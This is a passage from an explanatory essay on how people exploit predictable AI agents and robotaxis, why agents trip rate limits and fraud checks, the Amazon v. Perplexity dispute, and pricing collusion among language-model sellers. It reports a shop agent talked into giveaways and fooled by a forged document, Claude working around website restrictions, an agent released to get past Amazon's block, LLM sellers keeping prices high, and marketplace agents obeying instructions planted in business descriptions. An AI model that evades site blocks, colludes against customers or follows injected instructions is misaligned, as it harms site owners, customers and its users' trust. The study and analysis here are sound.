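on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 99%. If drivers yield 98% of the time, stepping out is worth −1, so the pedestrian waits, although 49 drivers out of 50 would have stopped. If the car always yields, stepping out is worth the full 1. With a cost of $C$ instead of 99, the threshold is $C/(1+C)$, so a realistic cost for a serious injury would put it even closer to 100%. A small doubt is enough to keep people on the curb, and a car that removes the doubt loses the game every time.

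People who know a self-driving car will give way can step in front of it as long as it has enough distance to brake. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compared riding in one to driving among unaccompanied five-year-olds. Millard-Ball also saw some benefit, since this behavior might turn city centers over to people on foot.

The argument also depends on pedestrians being able to tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people who can't tell may keep waiting. The caveat hardly applies to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because its cars have spinning sensors on the roof and anyone who lives near them soon learns what they are.

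### Repaying a person and repaying a machine

People often don't take advantage of one another even when they would benefit. They let strangers merge, and they return favors to people they will never meet again. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people treat AI the same way. In nine online experiments with 1,975 participants, each person played one short game for real money against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first experiments, the AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

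In one game, called the Trust game, the first player can either stop at once, which leaves both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents. When the first player was a person, 75% of second players chose the even split, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent. They hadn't expected the AI to be selfish, since 83% had predicted that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human partner.

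The difference was smaller in a version of chicken. Participants gave way to a person 69% of the time and to an AI agent 56% of the time, although they expected both to give way about equally often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI agent. Both results came from one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold in two-sided tests. A later repeat of the chicken game found less exploitation, perhaps partly because people were more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

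The researchers used a game called Stag Hunt to check whether people just wanted to beat a machine. In this game, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. People cooperated 86% of the time with a person and 80% with an AI agent, a difference that could easily be chance. So they took advantage of the AI mainly when it made them money. In the last experiment, the partner took a risk purely for the participant's benefit. Participants repaid a person 43% of the time and an AI agent 22% of the time, and those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

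In 2025, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 new participants in Japan with 604 from the earlier American data. They used the same instructions, translated into Japanese, and similar payments. These are the shares who cooperated:

| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
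| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average. Americans rated theirs at 0.7 after exploiting an AI agent and 1.5 after exploiting a person. Guilt may explain the difference in behavior, but participants reported it after choosing, so the study can't show that guilt caused the difference.

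Japanese people may still exploit AI more than they exploit people. The 10-point gap in the Trust game wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed in the two games combined. They have better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States, although most of it comes from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

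In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people in Spain played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. They cooperated with it as often as with humans in single games, but in repeated games they cooperated less and were more likely to exploit it, even though another person stood to lose. Conversation may increase cooperation at first. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 between rounds or before each series of rounds, and cooperation started near the level in an earlier experiment between humans.

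### What happens on the road

Stories about people exploiting robotaxis are easy to find. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which a driver says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs, even when it is their turn, because she knows they will stop.

People can also trap a robotaxi because it will stop for someone in its way. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo with three passengers inside, punched its windows and shouted at them for "giving money to a robot". According to SFist, this went on for six minutes. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and did not take remote control. The car drove off when the man got distracted and moved far enough away. A crowd in San Francisco also stopped three Waymos in the middle of the night and climbed on one of them. *Waymos stalled, confused as people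 climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that police cleared the crowd but had not confirmed any arrests. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) relays a report of a man who boxed in robotaxis and threw cartons of eggs at them.

These cases show that a rule meant to protect pedestrians can leave passengers stuck, but they don't show how often this happens. The driver in Austin wanted to save a few seconds, whereas the attackers seem to have been angry or showing off, and people like that attack ordinary cars too. One passenger whom cyclists surrounded in Los Angeles told a reporter that he felt safer without a human driver, who might have panicked.

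*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used traffic recorded by Waymo's own cars to compare how closely drivers cut in ahead of Waymos and ahead of other human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 meters in 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 9.57 meters in 3,172 cut-ins ahead of the others. In cases where the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 kilometers per hour, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 meters.

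Drivers may be exploiting Waymos when they cut in, but there are other explanations for their behavior. The typical driver who cut in ahead of a Waymo was going 6.9 kilometers per hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for those who cut in ahead of human-driven cars. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, and the researchers matched cases by the speed of the car behind, not by the difference in speed. Waymos also keep longer following distances, which changes the gaps drivers can choose from. The most dangerous cut-ins, with less than 5 meters to spare, made up 9.1% of those ahead of Waymos and 14.4% of those ahead of human-driven cars. The dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, when few drivers had met enough Waymos to learn how they behave. The data are reasonable evidence that people cut in differently ahead of Waymos, but weak evidence that they do so because they know the cars will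 brake.

Field tests with pedestrians are rarer. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car seat costume and observed 67 people who met the apparently empty car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most managed the encounter without trouble. But people who have never seen a driverless car can't know that it will always stop, so a single encounter doesn't test Millard-Ball's prediction.

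For *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times, and told them it might try to go first. When a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, the vehicle chose between full and half speed twice a second. It used a model in which each side becomes more likely to yield as the distance shrinks but is never certain to. The pedestrians behaved much as the model predicted, and most yielded before they got within a meter of the collision point.

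For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 meters per second, and an operator on board could cut its power. The best-fitting model implied that pedestrians would accept a collision to save about three seconds, but this reflects how harmless the vehicle was more than how people behave in real traffic. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty about yielding deterred people. The operator had to make an emergency stop three times. The pedestrians later said that they had been deliberately testing the operator, who was certain to give way, and that they would not have been so aggressive if no operator had been on board.

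### Talking a shopkeeper into a discount

An agent that runs on a language model can be predictable in a similar way, because it is trained to help whoever is talking to it. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the messaging service Slack. Employees persuaded it to issue discount codes, then to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

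The Wall Street Journal tried a later version in its newsroom that year. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then made everything free for a time. It also gave away a PlayStation and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The developers added a second agent as its boss, but the reporter got around both agents with a forged company board document.

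The customers in both trials were partly playing, everyone involved wanted to see what would break, and the models are now obsolete. The trials are poor evidence of how much money a shop run by a current model would lose to ordinary shoppers, but they do illustrate how asking for a discount differs from crossing a street. A pedestrian who wrongly expects a car to stop may die, whereas a customer who is refused a discount can ask again. $C$ in the crossing formula is therefore close to zero, and so is the threshold, which means that even a small chance of success makes asking worthwhile. If each new argument has a 10% chance of working, a customer who tries 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one discount.

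A little doubt about whether they will give way therefore won't protect a shopkeeper as it protects a driver. Anthropic reported that discounts fell by about 80% after it gave the AI agent running its shop an AI boss, although the boss still approved far more requests for leniency than it refused. A minimum price in the checkout software would be more reliable because no conversation could change it. But it would also stop the agent from making sensible exceptions, such as refunding a broken item, unless a person could approve them.

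### What it costs to stop giving way

Waymo has already made its cars less passive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a product director says the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt busy traffic, which is a broader reason than stopping people from exploiting them. Bindley also describes the complaints that followed. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and one startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers do, but that figure covers all of its driving, so it doesn't measure how the new style has affected safety.

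Assertiveness deters people only while they believe the car might not stop. If it always brakes in the end, regular pedestrians will probably find out, as three of Soni and Fox's volunteers did with the safety operator. A car could keep them uncertain by actually refusing to yield 2% of the time, which is enough to deter the pedestrian in the worked example. But if 10,000 people who hadn't heard about this, such as children and tourists, stepped out anyway, the car would fail to stop for 200 of them, which no company could defend.

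Soni and Fox suggest a milder threat, in which the car only comes uncomfortably close, but the car has to carry out this threat more often. If a near miss counts as a loss of 3 for a pedestrian on the same scale, the threshold drops to 75%, and the car has to refuse to yield more than a quarter of the time. Each near miss also carries some risk of a collision.

If people couldn't tell which cars drive themselves, they would be unsure whether a car would give way, even if the self-driving ones always did. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which people behaved normally when they weren't sure whether an AI was making the decisions. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that disguising machines in this way might backfire, because people who can't tell humans from machines might start treating humans as badly as they treat machines.

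Penalties could instead remove the benefit of exploiting the machine. Cooper and colleagues (2019) studied how to "bully-proof" autonomous vehicles, treating driving as a repeated game. They calculated a punishment severe enough to discourage the other driver with the least loss to the car, assuming the driver would act in their own best interest. In a test with human participants and a virtual car, the punishment made people bully the car less.

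On a real street, the car may never encounter the same driver again. If cutting in saves a driver five seconds and the driver is certain to meet the car again, a delay of just over five seconds next time removes the gain. If the chance of meeting again is only 1%, the delay has to be more than 500 seconds (over eight minutes), and the car's own passenger has to sit through it. A fleet could raise that chance by sharing a list of license plates among its cars, but then a taxi company would be keeping records on other drivers and punishing them.

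Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, ran an experiment with 1,152 people and AI agents that were selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they do with one another. An agent that deals with people through text may therefore do better if it returns favors but doesn't put up with everything than if it always gives in. This is harder for a car, which can't negotiate with someone who is already in the road.

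Cities could also rely on the law to deter people. Robotaxis could use their cameras to report people who block them, and a policy expert Wang interviewed in San Francisco wanted strict enforcement. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* doubts that any Western city would accept automatic fines based on facial recognition. It notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have all decriminalized jaywalking since 2020. It sees more promise in social disapproval like that which made smoking in restaurants unacceptable, perhaps helped by a loud alarm or a remote operator with a loudspeaker. Neither the alarm nor the operator would have stopped the man in San Francisco, because a crowd was cheering him on.

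The remaining choice is to change the street, and Millard-Ball described two ways to do it. A city could put up fences and remove crosswalks, which would keep cars moving but make life worse for everyone on foot. Or it could give busy streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge. If people who take advantage of a robotaxi only make its passenger wait an extra ten seconds while they cross, giving way may well be the right policy. The case for changing that policy is much stronger when someone is attacking the car and the passengers can't get away. Even then, the car shouldn't drive at the attacker, so the passengers mostly need a faster way to get help.

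## Why do agents set off fraud checks, rate limits and security defenses?

Websites routinely block visitors who look suspicious. Software usually makes the decision in a fraction of a second, based on a few measurements. An agent can therefore do exactly what its user asked, with the user's own account and money, and still look like a thief.

A rate limiter counts the requests from each account or network address and refuses any above a limit. A fraud system scores how unusual a transaction is and how closely it resembles past fraud. A security monitor looks for patterns of activity seen in earlier attacks. All of them respond to behavior, so the user's permission for the agent to act makes no difference unless the software can detect it.

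### Fifty requests a second

Many rate limiters work like a bucket of tokens. Suppose a limiter holds up to 100 tokens and adds 10 a second. Each request uses one token, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. A person clicking through pages sends too few requests to empty it. An agent that sends 50 requests a second uses 40 more tokens each second than the limiter adds, so a full bucket lasts 100/40 = 2.5 seconds. After that, the limiter refuses 80% of the agent's requests, because it adds only 10 tokens for every 50 requests.

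If the agent needs 1,000 pages and retries every refused request, it finishes in 90 seconds after sending 4,500 requests. At a steady 10 requests a second, it would finish in 100 seconds with no refusals. Sending faster saves ten seconds but leaves 3,500 refusals in the site's logs, which may lead the site to suspend the account.

### How one failure turns into 64 attempts

An agent often retries without the language model's knowledge. Suppose the model calls a tool, the tool calls a software library, and the library sends the request. If the request fails, the library tries four times before reporting an error. The tool then calls the library again, up to four times in all, and the model calls the tool up to four times. The site can receive

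$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

attempts, although the model has seen only four failures.

Retries do the most damage when the site is refusing requests because of the load. Suppose a group of agents has 12 new requests a second for a site that accepts 10. Without retries, the site refuses two a second. With up to 64 immediate attempts per request, the failed attempts pile up and compete with the new ones. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, then in a steady state

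$$1 - (1-p)^{64} = \tfrac{10}{12},$$

because ten of every twelve requests eventually succeed. This gives a $p$ of about 2.8%, so the agents send about 362 attempts a second to get 10 accepted. If only one layer retried, with four attempts, they would send about 28 a second and get the same 10 accepted. From the site's side, 362 attempts a second for so little work could easily look like an attempt to knock it offline.

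Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that such overloads spread because when one copy of a service fails, the remaining copies take on its work and become more likely to fail too. Amazon Web Services' guide *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one layer. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three retries of any operation across all layers combined. It describes an agent whose retries count against its own usage limit, so its requests compete with each other for the rest of the session and it finishes nothing.

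Another common remedy is backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure. Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, points out that this helps with short spikes but doesn't reduce the total work if new requests keep arriving regardless. In the example, 12 new requests would still arrive every second, so waiting would only postpone the retries. Backoff works better for a single agent that does one thing at a time, because waiting also delays its next request. A company that runs thousands of agents needs to limit the number of retries. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a limit that uses a second token bucket, on the client's side. Each retry takes tokens out, and successful requests put them back.

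An agent that retries a purchase may also buy the item twice, if the shop processed the first order but its confirmation got lost. A fraud system may then flag the two identical charges made within seconds of each other.

### An honest purchase that looks like fraud

Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent. A fraud system has learned that 60% of fraudulent purchases come from an unfamiliar device, compared with 5% of genuine ones. It has also learned that 40% of fraudulent purchases go through checkout in a few seconds, compared with 2% of genuine ones. If it treats these signs as independent, the odds that a purchase with both is fraudulent are

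$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{60}{5} \times \frac{40}{2} \approx 0.24,$$

or a probability of about 19%. A bank might well decline such a purchase or freeze the account, as the travel site did in the refund case.

Now suppose that 2% of genuine purchases come from customers' AI agents, which run on unfamiliar computers and check out in seconds. Among 100,000 purchases, 24 of the 100 frauds show both signs, and so do about 2,100 of the genuine purchases. The true probability that a purchase with both signs is fraudulent is therefore about 1.1%, and the system's estimate is 17 times too high. If the system declines all of these purchases, it blocks about 2,100 genuine ones along with the 24 frauds.

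Like the purchasing agent, the fraud system relied on outdated records. It also treated two signs as separate evidence when both now have the same innocent cause. The bank could retrain the system on recent purchases, but thieves can use agents too, so the new estimate might also become outdated.

### Alarms in the security team

Security monitors have a similar problem with agents that work inside a company. An agent investigating a failed backup may read settings files, check which accounts exist and connect to several servers at three in the morning, which an intruder who has just broken in might also do.

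Even a low rate of false alarms can take up a lot of a security team's time when an agent takes so many actions. If 0.1% of an agent's 20,000 daily actions raise false alarms, the team gets 20 a day, and at 15 minutes each they take five hours to check. The team may respond by ignoring alarms about that agent, which would be dangerous if someone later took control of it.

Some of the alarms will be justified, because permission to do a task doesn't cover every way of doing it. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, and a monitor that flagged this would have been correct.

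### Other people on the same network

People in an office, or customers of the same mobile provider, often share one network address. If the limiter with 100 tokens counts by address, an agent that sends 50 requests a second also uses up its colleagues' share. If the colleagues together send two requests a second, the limiter accepts 10 of every 52 requests once the bucket is empty, so the colleagues lose about 81% of theirs. If the site then blocks the address, they lose access and probably won't know why. The agent sees only its own refusals, so a world model trained on its logs would leave out this harm.

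The site's staff may also have to investigate what is happening. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity provides a rare public account of one such investigation, though mostly from Amazon's side. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes the complaint, in which Amazon says that "numerous" engineers and other skilled employees spent significant time distinguishing Perplexity's shopping agent from ordinary customers. The trial judge accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, the minimum loss for this kind of lawsuit. The court's opinion gives no total.

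### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the site. The dispute centers on the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the assistant, and Amazon could have used such a string to block it.

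*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's account of what followed. Amazon noticed the assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon restricted the assistant's access, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the restriction. Amazon then had to repeat its investigation. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after the block.

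Amazon's objections to Comet go beyond security. The blog Educated Guesswork identifies three in the complaint: that flaws in Comet endanger its users, that the assistant deprives them of Amazon's personalized shopping experience, and that Comet presents itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon also complained about the burden of automated traffic on its advertising systems, and it sells AI agents of its own. It might therefore have objected even to a slow, secure and clearly labeled shopping agent. An agent that predicts only whether it will look suspicious can miss a site owner's commercial reasons for refusing it.

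Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law and a similar California law. The trial judge issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the appeals court suspended it and then, on August 4, threw it out. Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers with it. The court also found little evidence that the assistant was driving away customers or creating security risks for Amazon.

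The decision is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or if it had more control over the assistant. Under the opinion, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. MLex (2026) reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against what agents may do. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

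*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorized agent had violated the terms of service they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

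On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law. The injunction is gone, but the lawsuit continues and Amazon still has its technical defenses. Other retailers may adopt technical defenses too. After the August decision, the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advised them to add bot detection, limits on how fast customers can make transactions, and fraud monitoring. This legal victory for one shopping agent could therefore make shops harder for all shopping agents to use.

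The ruling may also shift some of the risk to customers. If the customer is the one who accesses the store, the customer may also have broken its terms. If an agent continues after a block, its user could lose an account with years of orders and saved purchases, even if the agent's developer wins in court.

### Signed identification

A site can't verify the identity an agent claims in its user-agent string. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, adds a digital signature. The agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the site checks the signatures against the published one. Another program can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Each signature also expires and is tied to a particular site, which limits what someone could do with a copied signature.

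A site can use a signature to identify who runs an agent, but the signature doesn't prove that a customer approved a purchase. Card networks are trying to supply proof of approval. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed messages to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens, which replace the card number and can include the customer's limits. In the fraud example, the bank would then see a registered agent with permission to spend up to, say, $200, and would have much less reason to worry about the unfamiliar device. The bank still couldn't use these schemes to check whether the agent chose the right item, so a customer may still dispute a purchase that the agent had permission to make.

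An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. If shops turn away every agent that does so, developers have a reason to stop identifying their agents, and shops then have to suspect every unusually fast customer. Amazon has asked agents to identify themselves but also wants the right to refuse them. Both sides would probably do better if shops gave identified agents something in return, such as a published rate limit or an official way to place orders.

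### What an agent should do when a site refuses

A refusal gives the agent information that its world model lacked. The site has detected the agent and refused its request for a reason, which the form of the refusal often indicates.

| What the agent meets | Likely objection | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| "Too many requests" | Its speed | Wait as long as the site asks, then continue more slowly |
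| A request to confirm a payment or identity | The customer may not have approved this | Pause and ask the customer |
| A notice that agents may not use the site | Its presence | Stop and tell the customer |
| An alarm from an employer's security team | Its actions resemble an attack | Stop and explain the task to the team |

An ordinary server error, unlike a refusal, may have nothing to do with the agent, so one or two retries are reasonable. But an agent trained mainly to finish its tasks may treat a refusal as another error to overcome. Its developers can reduce this risk by enforcing the limits, including a single cap on retries, in the software around the model, where the model can't override them.

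The agent can also ask before it starts. If it needs 100,000 pages, the site may offer a bulk download or a higher limit. Before an unusual purchase, the customer can tell the bank to expect it. If a shop doesn't accept agents, the agent can find the product elsewhere or give the customer a list of what to buy.

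## What happens when the others who respond are AI agents?

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars. Used copies cost about $35. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose lab wanted a copy, watched the listings, worked out the cause, and explained it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post that the AI Incident Database has preserved.

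Both sellers evidently used programs to set their prices. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268,$$

an increase of about 27%. At that rate, a price of $135 takes 51 days to reach $23.7 million. Early on, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds take that almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93. The next day, after somebody had apparently noticed, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

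Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays the same. If bordeebook charges $100, profnath charges $99.83 and has the cheapest new copy. If profnath charges $100, bordeebook charges about $127. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin. Neither rule included any adjustment for the other program's response. If the product of the two multipliers is above 1, prices rise without limit, like the support office's forecasts when the slope was 1.2. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the same loop would have pushed both prices down. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise.

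### How software differs from people as a responder

A person repricing the book by hand would probably have been too embarrassed to go above a few hundred dollars. People also get tired, which ends many pointless exchanges. When one agent sends complaints and another answers them, neither gets tired, so the exchange can continue for hundreds of messages.

Software can also go wrong faster than people can intervene, as the flash crash showed. The booksellers' programs each changed their prices once a day. If they had done so every minute, the price would have climbed from $135 to $23.7 million in less than an hour.

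Many agents also run on the same model, so they may all make the same mistake at once. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of misreading a shop's notice, about one of them will misread it on a typical day. If 100 copies of a model read the notice, there may instead be a 1% chance that all of them misread it. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the shop can handle one wrong order a day much more easily than 100 on the same day.

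*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to work together. In conflict, their aims clash. In collusion, they cooperate at someone else's expense. It also names seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group that acts as if it had goals of its own), and security weaknesses that arise only among several agents. The book prices are an example of destabilizing dynamics, because each response set off the next. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that safety tests of a single agent can't predict such failures.

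### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Programs that learn can also push prices up, but in a way that benefits the sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with two sellers whose programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused the same simulated market. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, then seller $i$ sells

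$$q_i = \frac{100\,e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units in that round. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

If each seller gives its best response to the other's price, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 a round. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.65. It earns about 41 in that round, and the other earns about 20. If the other then drops to 1.47, the first seller can earn no more than about 22 a round until the other raises its price again. The first seller gains about 7 from the cut and loses more than 11 in each round of retaliation, so it ends up with less than if it had kept its price at 1.92, even if the retaliation lasts only one round.

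The Q-learning programs learned to retaliate in roughly this way without communicating. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that they punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Lee also cites researchers who think some such results arise because the programs experiment too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Fish and colleagues say that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them.

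Lee cites some evidence from real markets. In a study of German gas stations, margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this pattern if the higher margins depended on how the two programs responded to each other.

A seller whose program ignored reactions would cut its price, and customers would pay less. Anticipating reactions helps an agent achieve its own goal, but in this case it also makes customers pay more.

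### Language models that avoid price wars

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with agents that ran on GPT-4. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was software. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and wrote notes for its next turn. In half of the 42 games, the researchers repeated the importance of profit in the instructions, and in the other half they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. After 300 rounds, both groups of agents were charging more than the competitive price of 1.47, and the group reminded about profit was earning nearly as much as a monopolist.

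To find out why, the researchers searched the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, but 221 of those were about avoiding it. The researchers went back to earlier points in the games, replaced an agent's notes with one of these sentences and let the agent choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences in favor of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, so their content must have made a difference.

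The retaliation the agents tried to avoid was mild. In the group with higher prices, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was only about 0.01 lower. This is an average over ordinary price changes, so a deep cut might have provoked a stronger response. But if the small response is typical, the agents kept prices high partly because they overestimated how strongly their competitor would react.

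In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, so the effect persisted after two years of progress.

### Four copies stuck at the same bad price

Lee put four sellers in a similar market and varied which models ran them. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The models were cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

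Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. In 16 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers ended up with close to monopoly profits. In the other four, the price settled at 3.00, where about 93% of customers bought nothing and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 alone would have earned about 14 times as much in that round, and if all four sellers had made the same cut, each would have earned nearly six times as much. Yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

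One seller with different habits might have discovered this by accident. But mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Lee measured collusion as the share of a monopolist's extra profit that the sellers captured. It averaged 72% in all-Gemini markets and 79% in all-Claude markets, but 92% when two sellers ran on each model. When each seller ran on a different model, it fell to 2%. Average collusion across all the mixed markets did not differ significantly from the average in uniform ones.

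Competitors' early behavior could also mislead an agent. In rounds 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own prices. After that, they did so about a fifth of the time. An agent that based its predictions of their reactions on the early rounds would have overestimated the danger of undercutting for the rest of the game.

### Accepting the first offer

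The pricing experiments used a formula to simulate customers, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to represent both customers and businesses. In this simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search returned only the three best matches, the agents that ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got nearly the best possible results for their customers.

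But the agents hardly compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business that discovered this could earn more by responding a second sooner than by improving its offer. The businesses in the simulation couldn't react this way because they didn't learn from previous sales. How much customers would lose depends on how much better the later offers are.

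This habit may also explain why more choice often made customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents with more options contact more unsuitable businesses, which then send some of the earliest offers.

Some businesses in the simulation put false instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them or avoid their competitors. Agents that ran on GPT-4o often sent all their payments to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected. Such weaknesses would be more profitable to exploit if many agents shared a model, because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many others. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may have different weaknesses.

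### Forecasting an opponent in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models write a forecast of their opponent's next move before choosing their own. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time and also announced what they intended to do, but they could then do something else.

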